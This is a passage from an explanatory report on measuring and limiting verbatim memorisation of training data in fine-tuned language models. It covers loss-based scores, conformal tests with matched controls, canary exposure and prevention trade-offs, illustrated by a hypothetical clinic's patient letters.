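| Min-K, worst 20% of tokens | −0.09 | −0.46 |

Greedy decoding copies the whole first suffix. It fails at the tenth token of the second, because some other token almost certainly has a probability above 0.01. If a user supplies that token, greedy decoding completes the remaining 40, and even random sampling would complete them about 96% of the time. Neither perplexity nor sequence probability distinguishes between the two suffixes. Min-K does, but it rates the second as less likely to be training data, even though the model has memorised nearly all of it.

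The protection the unlikely token provides depends on what it is. If it is a comma, a user may type it by accident, and if it is a digit of Feld's patient number, an attacker can try all ten digits.

The third example concerns length. A document has 2,000 tokens with an average loss of 3.0 nats, so its perplexity is 20.1. Now suppose the model has memorised 50 of these tokens, and their loss falls to 0.05 nats each. The new average is

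(1,950 × 3.0 + 50 × 0.05) / 2,000 = 2.93 nats

and the perplexity is 18.7. A tester could easily put such a small change down to noise. Yet the model, given the text before the passage, writes all 50 tokens exactly in 8% of attempts under plain sampling, since exp(−50 × 0.05) = 0.082, and if each token has that loss, greedy decoding copies them every time. Min-K does no better here than perplexity. It averages the worst 400 tokens, which have a loss of 3.0 nats before and after. A 50-token window placed over the passage would show it at once, with a perplexity of 1.05.

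Averaging over documents has the same effect on a larger scale, because a few heavily memorised letters barely change the mean for thousands. Testing only a sample of the letters can miss the heavily memorised ones entirely. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 9,723 medical questions and answers and counted how many consecutive words of each the model reproduced correctly. The longest run was 16 words, but a sample of 455 examples was more likely to show a maximum of 8. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of leaving out the example with the longest run.

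Sequence probability falls with length, but perplexity hides this because it is an average per token. For a text of T tokens,

sequence probability = perplexity^(−T)

At a perplexity of 1.098, this gives about 39% for ten tokens, 0.95% for 50 and one in 125 million for 200. At the same perplexity, a short secret can therefore leak easily while a full page almost never appears under sampling. Comparing models also needs care, because they may split the same text into different tokens.

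Finally, teacher forcing corrects every mistake before it can affect the next prediction, whereas a model writing freely continues from its own errors. When Jang and colleagues stopped the forgetting early, token accuracy for their largest model had fallen from 93.4% to 66.0%, while extraction likelihood had fallen from 70.4% to 13.0%. Someone who looked only at token accuracy would have thought the text much easier to extract than it was. But supplying the true text can also reveal memorisation that generation misses, as in the second suffix above, where the model has memorised the 40 tokens after the one that stops greedy decoding.

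### Experiments in which loss and copying diverge

Shin and Kim (2026) give the clearest recent example in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Because they built the source that generated the sequences, they could calculate the lowest average loss any model could reach on new ones, which was 5.02 nats for the source discussed here. They trained one model normally. For the other, they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones but left the tokens to be predicted unchanged.

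| | Normal training | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss (nats) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Validation loss (nats) | 10.02 | 7.32 |
| 50-token training spans copied exactly | 55% | 79% |

The two models had the same training loss, but one copied far more. Validation loss would have been a misleading warning sign, since it was lower for the model that copied more. Neither model copied any span from the validation data, so the copied spans are not chance matches.

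Part of the gap may come from how Shin and Kim measured loss and copying. They averaged the loss over whole windows of 2,048 tokens, but tested copying only after at least 1,024 tokens of context. Their models also went through the same data about 65 times, far more than a clinic normally would. The experiment shows that equal loss need not mean equal copying, but it provides little evidence of how large the difference would be after ordinary fine-tuning.

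Two studies of fine-tuning are closer to the clinic's situation. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the longest exact run exceeded ten words by the tenth pass through the data, even though the average training loss was still above 1.0 nat, a level that might suggest the model had memorised little. But ten words is a short run, and some medical phrases of that length are common.

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples per dataset. They gave each model 12 to 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether it wrote the next 20 exactly. Without countermeasures, the average rate of exact copying in their main comparison ranged from 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B to 25.7% for Llama 3 70B. Copying often rose sharply before validation perplexity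 reached its lowest point. Developers commonly keep the version of a model with the lowest validation perplexity, but in these experiments that version copied substantially more than the one with the best task performance.

Validation perplexity measures how well a model predicts text outside its training set, and it can keep improving while the model memorises text from that set. A model can therefore leak a rare secret even when its validation loss looks good.

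### Using the scores to decide where to look

Token probabilities are still useful. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed 128 sequences through the training of Pythia 1B. The finished model could complete half of them exactly, and the other half were controls that it could not. The average loss on the memorised sequences separated from that on the controls within the first 1% of training. After 10,000 steps, token accuracy on the memorised sequences was above 80%, nearly twice that of the controls, although the model still could not complete many of them exactly.

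The exact test was also somewhat unstable. Eichin and colleagues took their sequences from an existing list of memorised text, but could not reproduce the exact completion for 10–20% of them. Only a small share of the tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. A mismatch this small changes exact match from 1 to 0 but hardly affects token accuracy.

A difference between group averages doesn't mean that each text can be classified reliably, and this study covers pretraining, not fine-tuning. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), which tested a Llama 2 model on medical text, provides some support in the fine-tuning case. Given the first half of a sequence, the model completed the second half more accurately when its perplexity on the sequence was lower. The base model's perplexity did not predict which sequences it would memorise during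 fine-tuning. The clinic therefore can't use the base model to identify the letters at risk and has to score them after fine-tuning.

The best argument for these scores is that the tester can keep the loss for each token instead of averaging them. The clinic could use these losses for the window-by-window comparison with the retain-only model. It should also flag long runs of tokens where the model's top choice is correct, because greedy decoding can copy a passage that sampling almost never produces. It could then run the slower extraction tests on only the flagged passages. The first step needs just one pass per letter and model, so the clinic can check all its letters instead of a sample.

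Even a 50-token window is too wide for an eight-digit number, so the clinic should score known secrets separately. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do this for names, email addresses and diagnoses, and they take care that the model cannot copy the answer from the prompt. In one test, they fine-tune a model on clinical cases, each with an invented patient identifier, then give it only the identifier and measure the probability of the diagnosis. When a student essay mentions the same private detail more than once, they start the context after the previous mention. The clinic would need to do the same if Feld's letter gave her patient number twice.

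## How can memorised text be told from text that is merely predictable?

Suppose the clinic's model reproduces a 50-token passage of Marta Feld's letter in 2% of attempts. To judge whether that is evidence of memorisation, the clinic needs to know how often the model reproduces comparable passages that were never in its training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use an extreme case to show how badly a test can mislead without that comparison. They gave a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat them word for word. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries too recent to be in that data. The model was copying the prompt in both cases, but the first figure alone might look like evidence of extensive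 memorisation.

The same error can be harder to spot. One published method searches for an odd string of tokens that makes a model produce a target text, and counts the text as memorised if the string is shorter than the text. Using a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Llama may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this result is not evidence that it did, because the method also succeeded on a remark the model could not have memorised.

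Models sometimes complete text that seems to be in neither the prompt nor the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models completed exactly when given the first half. They then deleted these sequences from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. A few were simple patterns such as counting, but many had near-copies elsewhere in the data. When the researchers deleted partial matches too, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the 40% was therefore probably memorisation of near-copies. This means a text is a valid control only if its near-copies are also missing from the training data.

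### The matched comparison, step by step

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical procedure called a conformal test:

1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test.
2. Choose N matched controls. These come from outside the training data but resemble the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score.
3. Fix the model, prompts, decoding rule, score and acceptable false-positive rate α in advance.
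4. Score the candidates and controls in exactly the same way.
5. Compute a p-value for each candidate, and claim that the model has memorised it only if p ≤ α.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If the candidate were just another text from outside the training data, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1 scores. It would land in the top 5% at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself.

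Suppose the clinic has 99 control letters, and their five highest sequence probabilities are 0.31, 0.12, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.008. Feld's passage has a probability of 0.02. Four controls have probabilities at least as high, so p = (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05, and the clinic can claim memorisation at a false-positive rate of 5%.

The same rule can be written as a threshold. Let K be α(N + 1), rounded down. A candidate passes if it scores higher than the K-th highest control. When α is 5%, the K-th highest control scores 0.008. At 1%, the candidate has to beat the highest control, which scores 0.31, and Feld's passage fails. At 0.1%, K is zero and no candidate can pass, so a clinic that wants a test this strict needs at least 999 controls.

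The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of controls the clinic might have drawn. Any particular set of 99 may be unusually easy or hard to predict, so the true rate for a nominal 5% test could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. If the clinic tests 4,000 letters at 5%, it should expect about 200 claims of memorisation even if the model has memorised none of them.

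### Short matches on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training cutoff. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
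| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Sequence probability needed at α = 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Share of training passages above that threshold, minus α | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For the short suffixes, about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) are false positives. All the candidates were in the training data, so "false positive" here means a match that the text's predictability could explain without memorisation. The comparison gives this share but does not identify which passages belong to it. For the long suffixes, the floor comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before 2024.

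Short suffixes produce ten times as many exact matches (top row) but provide less evidence of memorisation (bottom row). So many controls also score high that a passage stands out only if the model is almost certain to produce it.

Researchers disagree about whether short matches show that a fine-tuned model has memorised a text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models on some books, then had them expand plot summaries of other books that had probably been in their earlier training data. They pooled 100 outputs per excerpt, counted every run of at least five matching words, and reported that these runs covered up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five-word matches are often coincidences and that the summaries supply many of the words.

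The researchers could have checked this by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, but they did not. Their synthetic-data experiment gives some reason for concern, because GPT-4o fine-tuned on invented stories still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result they described as near-zero extraction. Cooper's objection means that nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% coverage reflects memorisation. It doesn't apply to the longest single matches, which run to about 460 words and are strong evidence of memorisation.

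### Thresholds for whole books

To measure how much of one particular book a model has memorised, Cooper and colleagues use a simpler comparison. They pair a book from Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author, and score every 50-token suffix in both. The threshold is the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. First they remove quotations from older sources, since *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". The results for the 70B model were:

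| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share above 100,000 × threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | – |

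Even a probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token suffix corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token, or a perplexity of 2.6, which is very low for original prose.

This procedure does not give a false-positive rate, because the windows overlap and each threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in one control book. The books are also imperfectly matched. *The Hunger Games* may be easier to predict than a later book in the series because so many websites discuss its plot. The margin in the last column is smaller than it looks, since a factor of 100,000 over 50 tokens is only a 26% higher probability per token. Claims about passages just above the threshold are therefore fairly weak. But a mismatch probably could not lift half a novel above the most predictable passage of its control, and the result for *Killer Instinct* shows that the procedure does not flag every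 older book.

### Memorised but not extractable

Nobody could obtain most of these passages by sampling. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of getting at least one exact copy requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of extractable memorisation, with two conditions:

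- The passage scores above the threshold from a matched comparison.
- A fixed procedure produces the passage within a realistic number of attempts, with a high probability such as 95%.

With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, compared with the 68.5% that counts as memorised. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share to 18.7%. The choice of limit is a judgement, and the result also depends on the decoding method. Using about as much compute as 20 samples per passage, beam search recovered text, amounting to 1.8% of the book, that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed.

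If Feld's letter meets only the first of the two conditions, an ordinary user is unlikely to obtain the passage by sampling. The weights still hold information about it, though, which could matter to the clinic for a deletion request.

### What a failed test does not show

If the clinic tries to remove Feld's letter and the p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.4, the model has not necessarily forgotten the letter. The test limits how often the clinic wrongly claims memorisation, not how often it misses it. At α = 0.1% with 50-token suffixes, the test did not flag about 97% of Wikipedia training passages as memorised, though some of them may well have been.

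Bad controls can distort the result in either direction. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates would be without training, the threshold is too low and the clinic will claim memorisation too often. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold is too high. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised the estimated memorisation rate at the strictest level from 0.44% to 3.06%.

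Choosing controls by date is convenient but risky. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that vocabulary, topics and style drift over time, so newer texts differ from older ones in more than whether the model was trained on them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) proposes trying to separate the two groups without using the model. If that works better than guessing, the groups are poorly matched. Cut-off dates are also unreliable. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that its training data may include material from after the cut-off.

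### Changing the model instead of the text

The conformal test compares different texts on one model. An older measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares different models on one text:

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used token accuracy to measure counterfactual memorisation. A value near 0 means that training on a text made little difference to how well the models predict it, and a high value means that they predict it well only after training on it. Templated notices about stock options scored about 0.04, while an old press release in capital letters scored 0.65. Very difficult texts also scored low, because the models predicted them badly even after training.

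This measure doesn't need a similar text, since each text serves as its own control, but it requires training many models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of the texts, so every text was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The same 400 models can be used to measure every text in a dataset, but this approach is still impractical for most large models.

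Duplicates also affect the two approaches differently. If the clinic's files contain two copies of Feld's letter, removing one changes little, so each copy has low counterfactual memorisation even if the model can recite the letter. A matched comparison can still flag the letter. The clinic would have to remove both copies at once to measure what the model learned from it.

Two substitutes need less computation because they avoid retraining for every text. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) divide the probability of a suffix after its true prefix by its average probability after randomly chosen prefixes. A common phrase is probable after many prefixes, so its ratio is low. On the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier methods would classify as memorised failed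 this check. In a small experiment with 50 text pairs, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. But a high ratio doesn't always mean the text was memorised. If the prefix counts from 1 to 50, the numbers from 51 to 100 are far more likely after it than after a random prefix, even if the model never memorised them. A patient number that the model copies from the doctors' notes in the prefix would also have a high ratio.

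Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, use a stricter standard than counterfactual memorisation. They count a text as memorised only once the model's loss on it during training falls below the lowest loss it would ever reach in a training run that left that text out. To avoid a separate run for each text, they substitute the loss on a comparable held-out text. This worked well for artificial languages, where they could match strings by frequency, but it is harder to find an equally predictable match for a real letter.

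### Controls for a fine-tuned model

The clinic is in a better position than someone testing a commercial model, because it controls the fine-tuning data. Before training, it can set aside a random sample of its letters as controls, with the same mix of authors, dates and templates as the rest. It should divide the data by patient, not by letter, because a training letter about Feld would contaminate a control letter about the same patient. It also has to check for copied passages and for letters that were in the base model's training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise take their non-members from a held-out part of each dataset. Researchers can avoid earlier exposure in experiments by using invented documents. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models completed almost none of the held-out invented texts at any point in training.

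Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning cannot replace testing on held-out letters. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show why in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents inserted, and compared the result with the official run, which used the same data without those insertions.

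Held-out scientific papers became easier to predict by 0.042 nats per token. Papers inserted once improved by only 0.023 nats more than their held-out partners. Without the partners, a tester would have mistaken a general improvement on scientific papers for memorisation of particular ones.

The experiment also shows that a single exposure may be hard to detect. With the official run as a reference and one threshold for all types of document, a standard test at a 1% false-positive rate caught only 3.8% of the documents inserted once. Repetition made detection much easier, and the test caught most papers somewhere between four and eight insertions. Pooling documents also helped, and 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the collection had been in the training data, at a 5% false-positive rate. Fine-tuning a model on a clinic's letters for several passes may therefore leave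 clearer traces, although an experiment on a small model in a huge training run is only a rough guide to fine-tuning.

When the reference model was a separate run on the same data in a different order, 14 pairs were enough, but when it was the model from before the final stage, 87 were needed. By analogy, a retain-only model should be a much better reference for the clinic than the base model. The clinic could use the difference in log-probability between the fine-tuned model and the retain-only model as the score in the conformal test, provided neither model was trained on the control letters. Taking the difference would remove much of the variation due to how predictable each letter is, and the controls would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

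The natural controls for a secret as short as Feld's patient number are the other numbers that could have appeared in its place, since whole letters are poor controls for something so short.

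## What do planted secrets show about memorisation in fine-tuning?

If the clinic invents a patient, it can choose the patient number, how often it appears and what surrounds it, which it can't do with a real letter. Researchers test memorisation by planting invented records with known secrets, called canaries, in the training data. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, trace the method to a 2019 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues and describe its main score, exposure, as a standard diagnostic for large language models.

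### How exposure works

After fine-tuning, the tester gives the model the text around the secret and computes the probability of every value the secret could have had. The tester then ranks these candidates from most to least probable. Exposure depends only on the rank of the true secret:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. If the true code ranks first, exposure is at its maximum, log₂ 10,000 = 13.29. Rank 100 gives log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 100 = 6.64, and rank 10,000 gives 0. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when working down the model's ranking. A random code that the model was never trained on is equally likely to have any rank, so the median exposure without memorisation is about 1 rather than 0.

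Exposure is also the p-value of a matched comparison, expressed on a log scale. The 9,999 other codes are the controls, p is the planted code's rank divided by 10,000, and exposure is −log₂ p. These controls are unusually good because the planted code was chosen at random. Real patient numbers may not be random. For instance, if the clinic's numbers begin with the year of registration, a model may rank plausible numbers highly without having memorised any of them.

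The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. It is 26.6 for an eight-digit number like Marta Feld's and 13.3 for a four-digit code, so an exposure of 13 is close to the maximum only for the four-digit code.

Even a code at the ceiling may never appear in the model's output. In the earlier example of Feld's number, greedy decoding always picks a wrong first digit, which has a probability of 50%. The model may spread that 50% over the ten million numbers that begin with that digit, while the true number alone has a probability of about 35%. The true number would then rank first by a wide margin, although greedy decoding never produces it. The ranking also compares codes only with other codes, but a model writing freely may produce something that isn't a code at all.

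### The OpenAI experiments

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, published in October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI studied in detail how much canary results depend on the canary's design. They computed the loss only on the model's reply, as in the clinic's case, and every canary had the code in its reply. They varied what the input revealed about the code, how often the canary appeared, when it appeared during training, and which other canaries were in the data. Canaries replaced ordinary examples, so the length of training stayed the same.

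They used three main tasks:

- **Email rewriting.** Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to turn rough drafts into formal emails. Each canary had an invented sender and a four-digit code in the signature.
- **Banking77.** GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, learned to label bank customers' questions by topic. The canaries added a customer's name and a four-digit request reference.
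- **Screen grounding.** Four models that process both images and text learned to locate a described button or field in a screenshot. The canaries instead required the model to type a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP.

The email task gives the most control, but the models could already do it fairly well before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved their performance on the other two tasks. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 56% to above 91%. The researchers also ran tests on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables.

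The screen codes have 2⁴³ possible values, too many to rank, so the researchers compared each code with 19,999 random alternatives. This makes the highest possible score 14.29. Beating every alternative in the sample is limited evidence of memorisation, because a code could quite easily do so while over a billion untested codes ranked above it. This may partly explain why, after each code had appeared 16 times, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the true code first in 199 of 216 tests but wrote it correctly in only 73.

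### Copying and recall

Whether the input contained the code had the largest effect. In the "visible" condition, the input contained the code. In the "hidden" condition, "[redacted]" or a masked patch of the screenshot replaced the code in the input, but the target reply still contained it. The researchers then measured exposure in both groups of models with the code hidden.

| Task and model | Median exposure, code visible in training | Appearances needed for the median to reach the ceiling, code hidden in training |
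|---|---|---|
| Banking77, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 16 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 32 |
| Screen grounding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 4 |

After 64 canary appearances in the visible condition, GPT-OSS-20B was barely distinguishable from a model trained without canaries, whose median exposure was 0.98. This is probably because the model could copy the visible code, so memorising it would have helped little.

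A correct code in the output could therefore come from copying or from recall. To distinguish the two, the researchers tested each model with the original code in the input, with the code hidden, and with a different code substituted for it. A model that copies should write the substitute and fail when the code is hidden, while a model that recalls the code can produce it even when it is hidden. The models trained on visible codes behaved like copiers. At the highest number of appearances, GPT-OSS-20B reproduced the substitute in every case and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 91.2% of cases. Testing only with the original code in the prompt would have shown perfect "extraction" from models that could not produce any code once it was hidden.

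For the clinic, this means a patient number that always appears in the doctors' notes is at much less risk than one that appears only in the letter. It also suggests that redacting the numbers from the notes but not the letters could make things worse, because it would create the hidden condition, in which the models memorised the codes after a few appearances.

Tests that hide the code can miss some memorisation, however. In further email experiments, the input contained the code in an encoded form, such as a 14-digit binary number. After 64 appearances, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B wrote all 64 training codes correctly when given the binary versions. Neither converted any of 256 new binary numbers correctly, though both could copy most of the same codes from ordinary digits. This suggests that they had memorised the training codes rather than fully learned the conversion rule. They had partly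 learned the rule, since they usually got the first digit right, but they were little better than chance on the last.

The models had apparently memorised many of the pairs of binary number and code. When the researchers attached one canary's binary number to another canary's email, the models usually wrote the code that belonged to the number. In separate runs with up to 512 appearances, both models produced all of the codes when the prompt included the binary number, but none when it was hidden. A test with the number hidden would therefore have missed these memorised pairs. The clinic would face the same problem if its notes contained an internal file reference that the model had learned to associate with a patient number. It would have to test with the reference in the prompt, and also with new references to rule out the possibility that the model had learned a general rule for converting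 references to patient numbers.

### Repetition, timing and other canaries

Repeating a secret more often raised its exposure steeply. For hidden codes on Banking77, median exposure was about 4 after four appearances, 8.9 after eight and at the ceiling after 16. But the number of appearances needed to reach high exposure varies. Qwen3-14B on TAT-QA was still at 2.46 after 16 appearances and reached the ceiling at 32. The models had different learning rates, so these figures can't show whether larger models memorise more.

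Timing mattered even when the number of appearances stayed the same. In the email task, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on each canary eight times. Moving those appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80, which means the typical code rose in rank from about 1,040th to 90th.

This experiment used a constant learning rate, which means that the size of the training steps did not systematically shrink. Many developers instead lower the rate towards zero as training proceeds. When Schwarzschild and colleagues did this on Banking77, the effect reversed. These are the median exposures after eight appearances:

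| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

A canary that appears late has had less time to fade, but if the learning rate is nearly zero by then, it hardly changes the weights. The Banking77 comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the schedule, because the falling rate started at twice the constant one. In the screen experiments, both schedules had the same peak rate, and the same reversal appeared in all four models. The reversal also persisted when the researchers tested early and late canaries after about the same delay, so a longer time to forget the early ones does not explain it.

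When a secret appeared twice while the learning rate was falling, its exposure in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was higher if the appearances were 125 training steps apart than if they were 16 apart. This may be because the wider gap meant the first appearance came earlier, when the learning rate was higher.

A canary's exposure could depend heavily on the other canaries in the data. When every Banking77 canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.36. When the data also included canaries that appeared 16, 32 or 64 times, the median for those appearing four times was at the ceiling of 13.29. An auditor could conclude from the first design that four appearances are fairly safe, and from the second that they are enough for the model to rank the true code first.

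The mixed runs also contained many more canary examples, 1,856 instead of 256, and correspondingly fewer ordinary ones. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B on emails, the researchers kept the total number of canaries fixed and moved a second group of canaries from just after the measured group to just before it. Exposure rose for 86% of the measured canaries, with a median increase of 4.77, so the total number of canaries can't be the whole explanation.

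The earlier group may have taught the model the format of the records, but that doesn't seem to be enough to explain the higher exposure. When the researchers replaced that group with 512 different canaries that each appeared once, median exposure was only 1.16, compared with 7.21 for the repeated group. This was a single training run.

### Studies with real personal data

Invented codes are tidier than real data, so experiments on real data are a useful comparison. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. They trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the next on 20% and so on, and prompted each with 25,000 snippets of unrelated web text. Under top-k sampling, the model trained on all the addresses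 output over seven times as many of the first 10% as the model trained on that 10% alone. This supports the finding that a record's risk depends on what else is in the data.

In the same study, some addresses were not extractable at the first check after the model was trained on them, but became extractable later without appearing again, usually because later training text contained similar names. The researchers found 177 such cases. When they removed the text with overlapping names and repeated that stage of training, all but ten of the addresses stayed unextractable. A clinic that tests its model and then fine-tunes it on another year's letters would therefore have to test the old records again. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the extracted addresses and retrained the model, other addresses became extractable that had not been before.

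Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, come closest to the clinic's situation. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 real discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. They masked personal details in the targets, so these appeared only in the inputs. For Llama 3.2 1B, the number of times a name appeared in the data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. They suspect that a name's context and usefulness for the task matter more. They do not state whether the loss covered the inputs. If it did not, no training step directly taught the model to predict the names, which could also explain why repetition had a weak effect.

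Their results also show why real names are harder to interpret than random codes. The fine-tuned model produced 17,725 different names from the dataset when the prompt presented the task as data recovery, compared with 1,334 for a plain prompt. Szep and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt underestimates memorisation. But the base model, before fine-tuning on the summaries, produced 17,282 names with the recovery prompt, so most of the names are not evidence of memorisation during fine-tuning.

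### What an audit must report

A canary result is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed. The clinic should report whether the training input contained the secret, and give separate results for prompts where the secret was visible, hidden or substituted. It should state the number of candidates and report both exposure and the share of secrets that the model wrote out. It also needs a baseline from canaries that it created in the same way but left out of the training data. Finally, it should report how often and when each canary appeared, how the learning rate changed, how long after the last appearance it ran the test, and what other canaries were in the data.

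How much leakage an audit detects also depends on the kind of text in the canary. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on Enron emails, adding a little random noise to the training steps to protect privacy. They compared several types of canary, including random tokens, held-out real emails and templates filled with invented personal details. Only canaries written by a language model, at a fairly high sampling temperature to make them unusual, revealed leakage above the level the researchers considered worrying, so an auditor who used any of the other types would have passed the model.

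No single type of planted secret, or canary, suits every test. In one set of experiments without noise, more unusual canaries worked best for membership tests, while more natural ones worked best for extraction. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) describes a similar conflict, in which models memorise improbable text more readily but are unlikely to produce it in ordinary use.

A low reading therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the clinic's real records. One letter may contain a patient number that the model can copy from the notes, a diagnosis that it can infer from them, and a remark that appears nowhere else. A canary with a visible code is a reasonable stand-in only for the number. Exposure is also based on the assumption that secrets are rare and isolated, whereas real patients have several letters each and relatives with the same surname. Kouam and colleagues tested models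 that predict people's movements, where this assumption fails, and found that exposure measured with canaries did not correlate with how strongly the models had memorised real journeys. Those are not language models, but the clinic's letters may not meet the assumption either.

Even if the canaries are perfect stand-ins for the letters, chance also limits what the test can show. If the clinic plants 64 canaries and the model reproduces none of them, the true rate of reproduction could still plausibly be as high as 4.6%, or more than 180 of 4,000 letters.

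## How well can memorisation be prevented, and what does it cost?

The clinic could prevent its model from memorising Marta Feld's letter by not fine-tuning it, but the model would then write poor discharge letters. A fair test of a prevention method therefore needs to measure both how much the model memorises and how well it does its task. Most methods have a strength setting that affects both.

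Researchers compare prevention methods by training the model many times with each method at different strengths, then plotting memorisation against the loss on held-out task data. Lower is better on both axes, so a method's best settings form a curve along the lower left of its points. The closer that curve lies to the lower-left corner, the better the method. Comparing single settings can mislead, because a strong setting of a poor method may reduce memorisation more than a weak setting of a good one.

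### An early trade-off with planted secrets

Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, showed how much the choice of setting matters. They planted 50 canaries in Reddit posts, trained predictive-text models on them and counted how many canaries each model finished correctly when given all but the last two words. One of the methods they tested was L2 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights. Developers normally choose the strength of this penalty that gives the lowest loss on held-out text. These are the results for an LSTM, an older type of language model, when 128 training examples contained each canary:

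| Strength of the penalty | Held-out loss (nats) | Canaries completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.90 | 46 |
| 0.0000005 (lowest held-out loss) | 3.88 | 47 |
| 0.000005 | 4.04 | 32 |
| 0.00001 | 4.14 | 10 |

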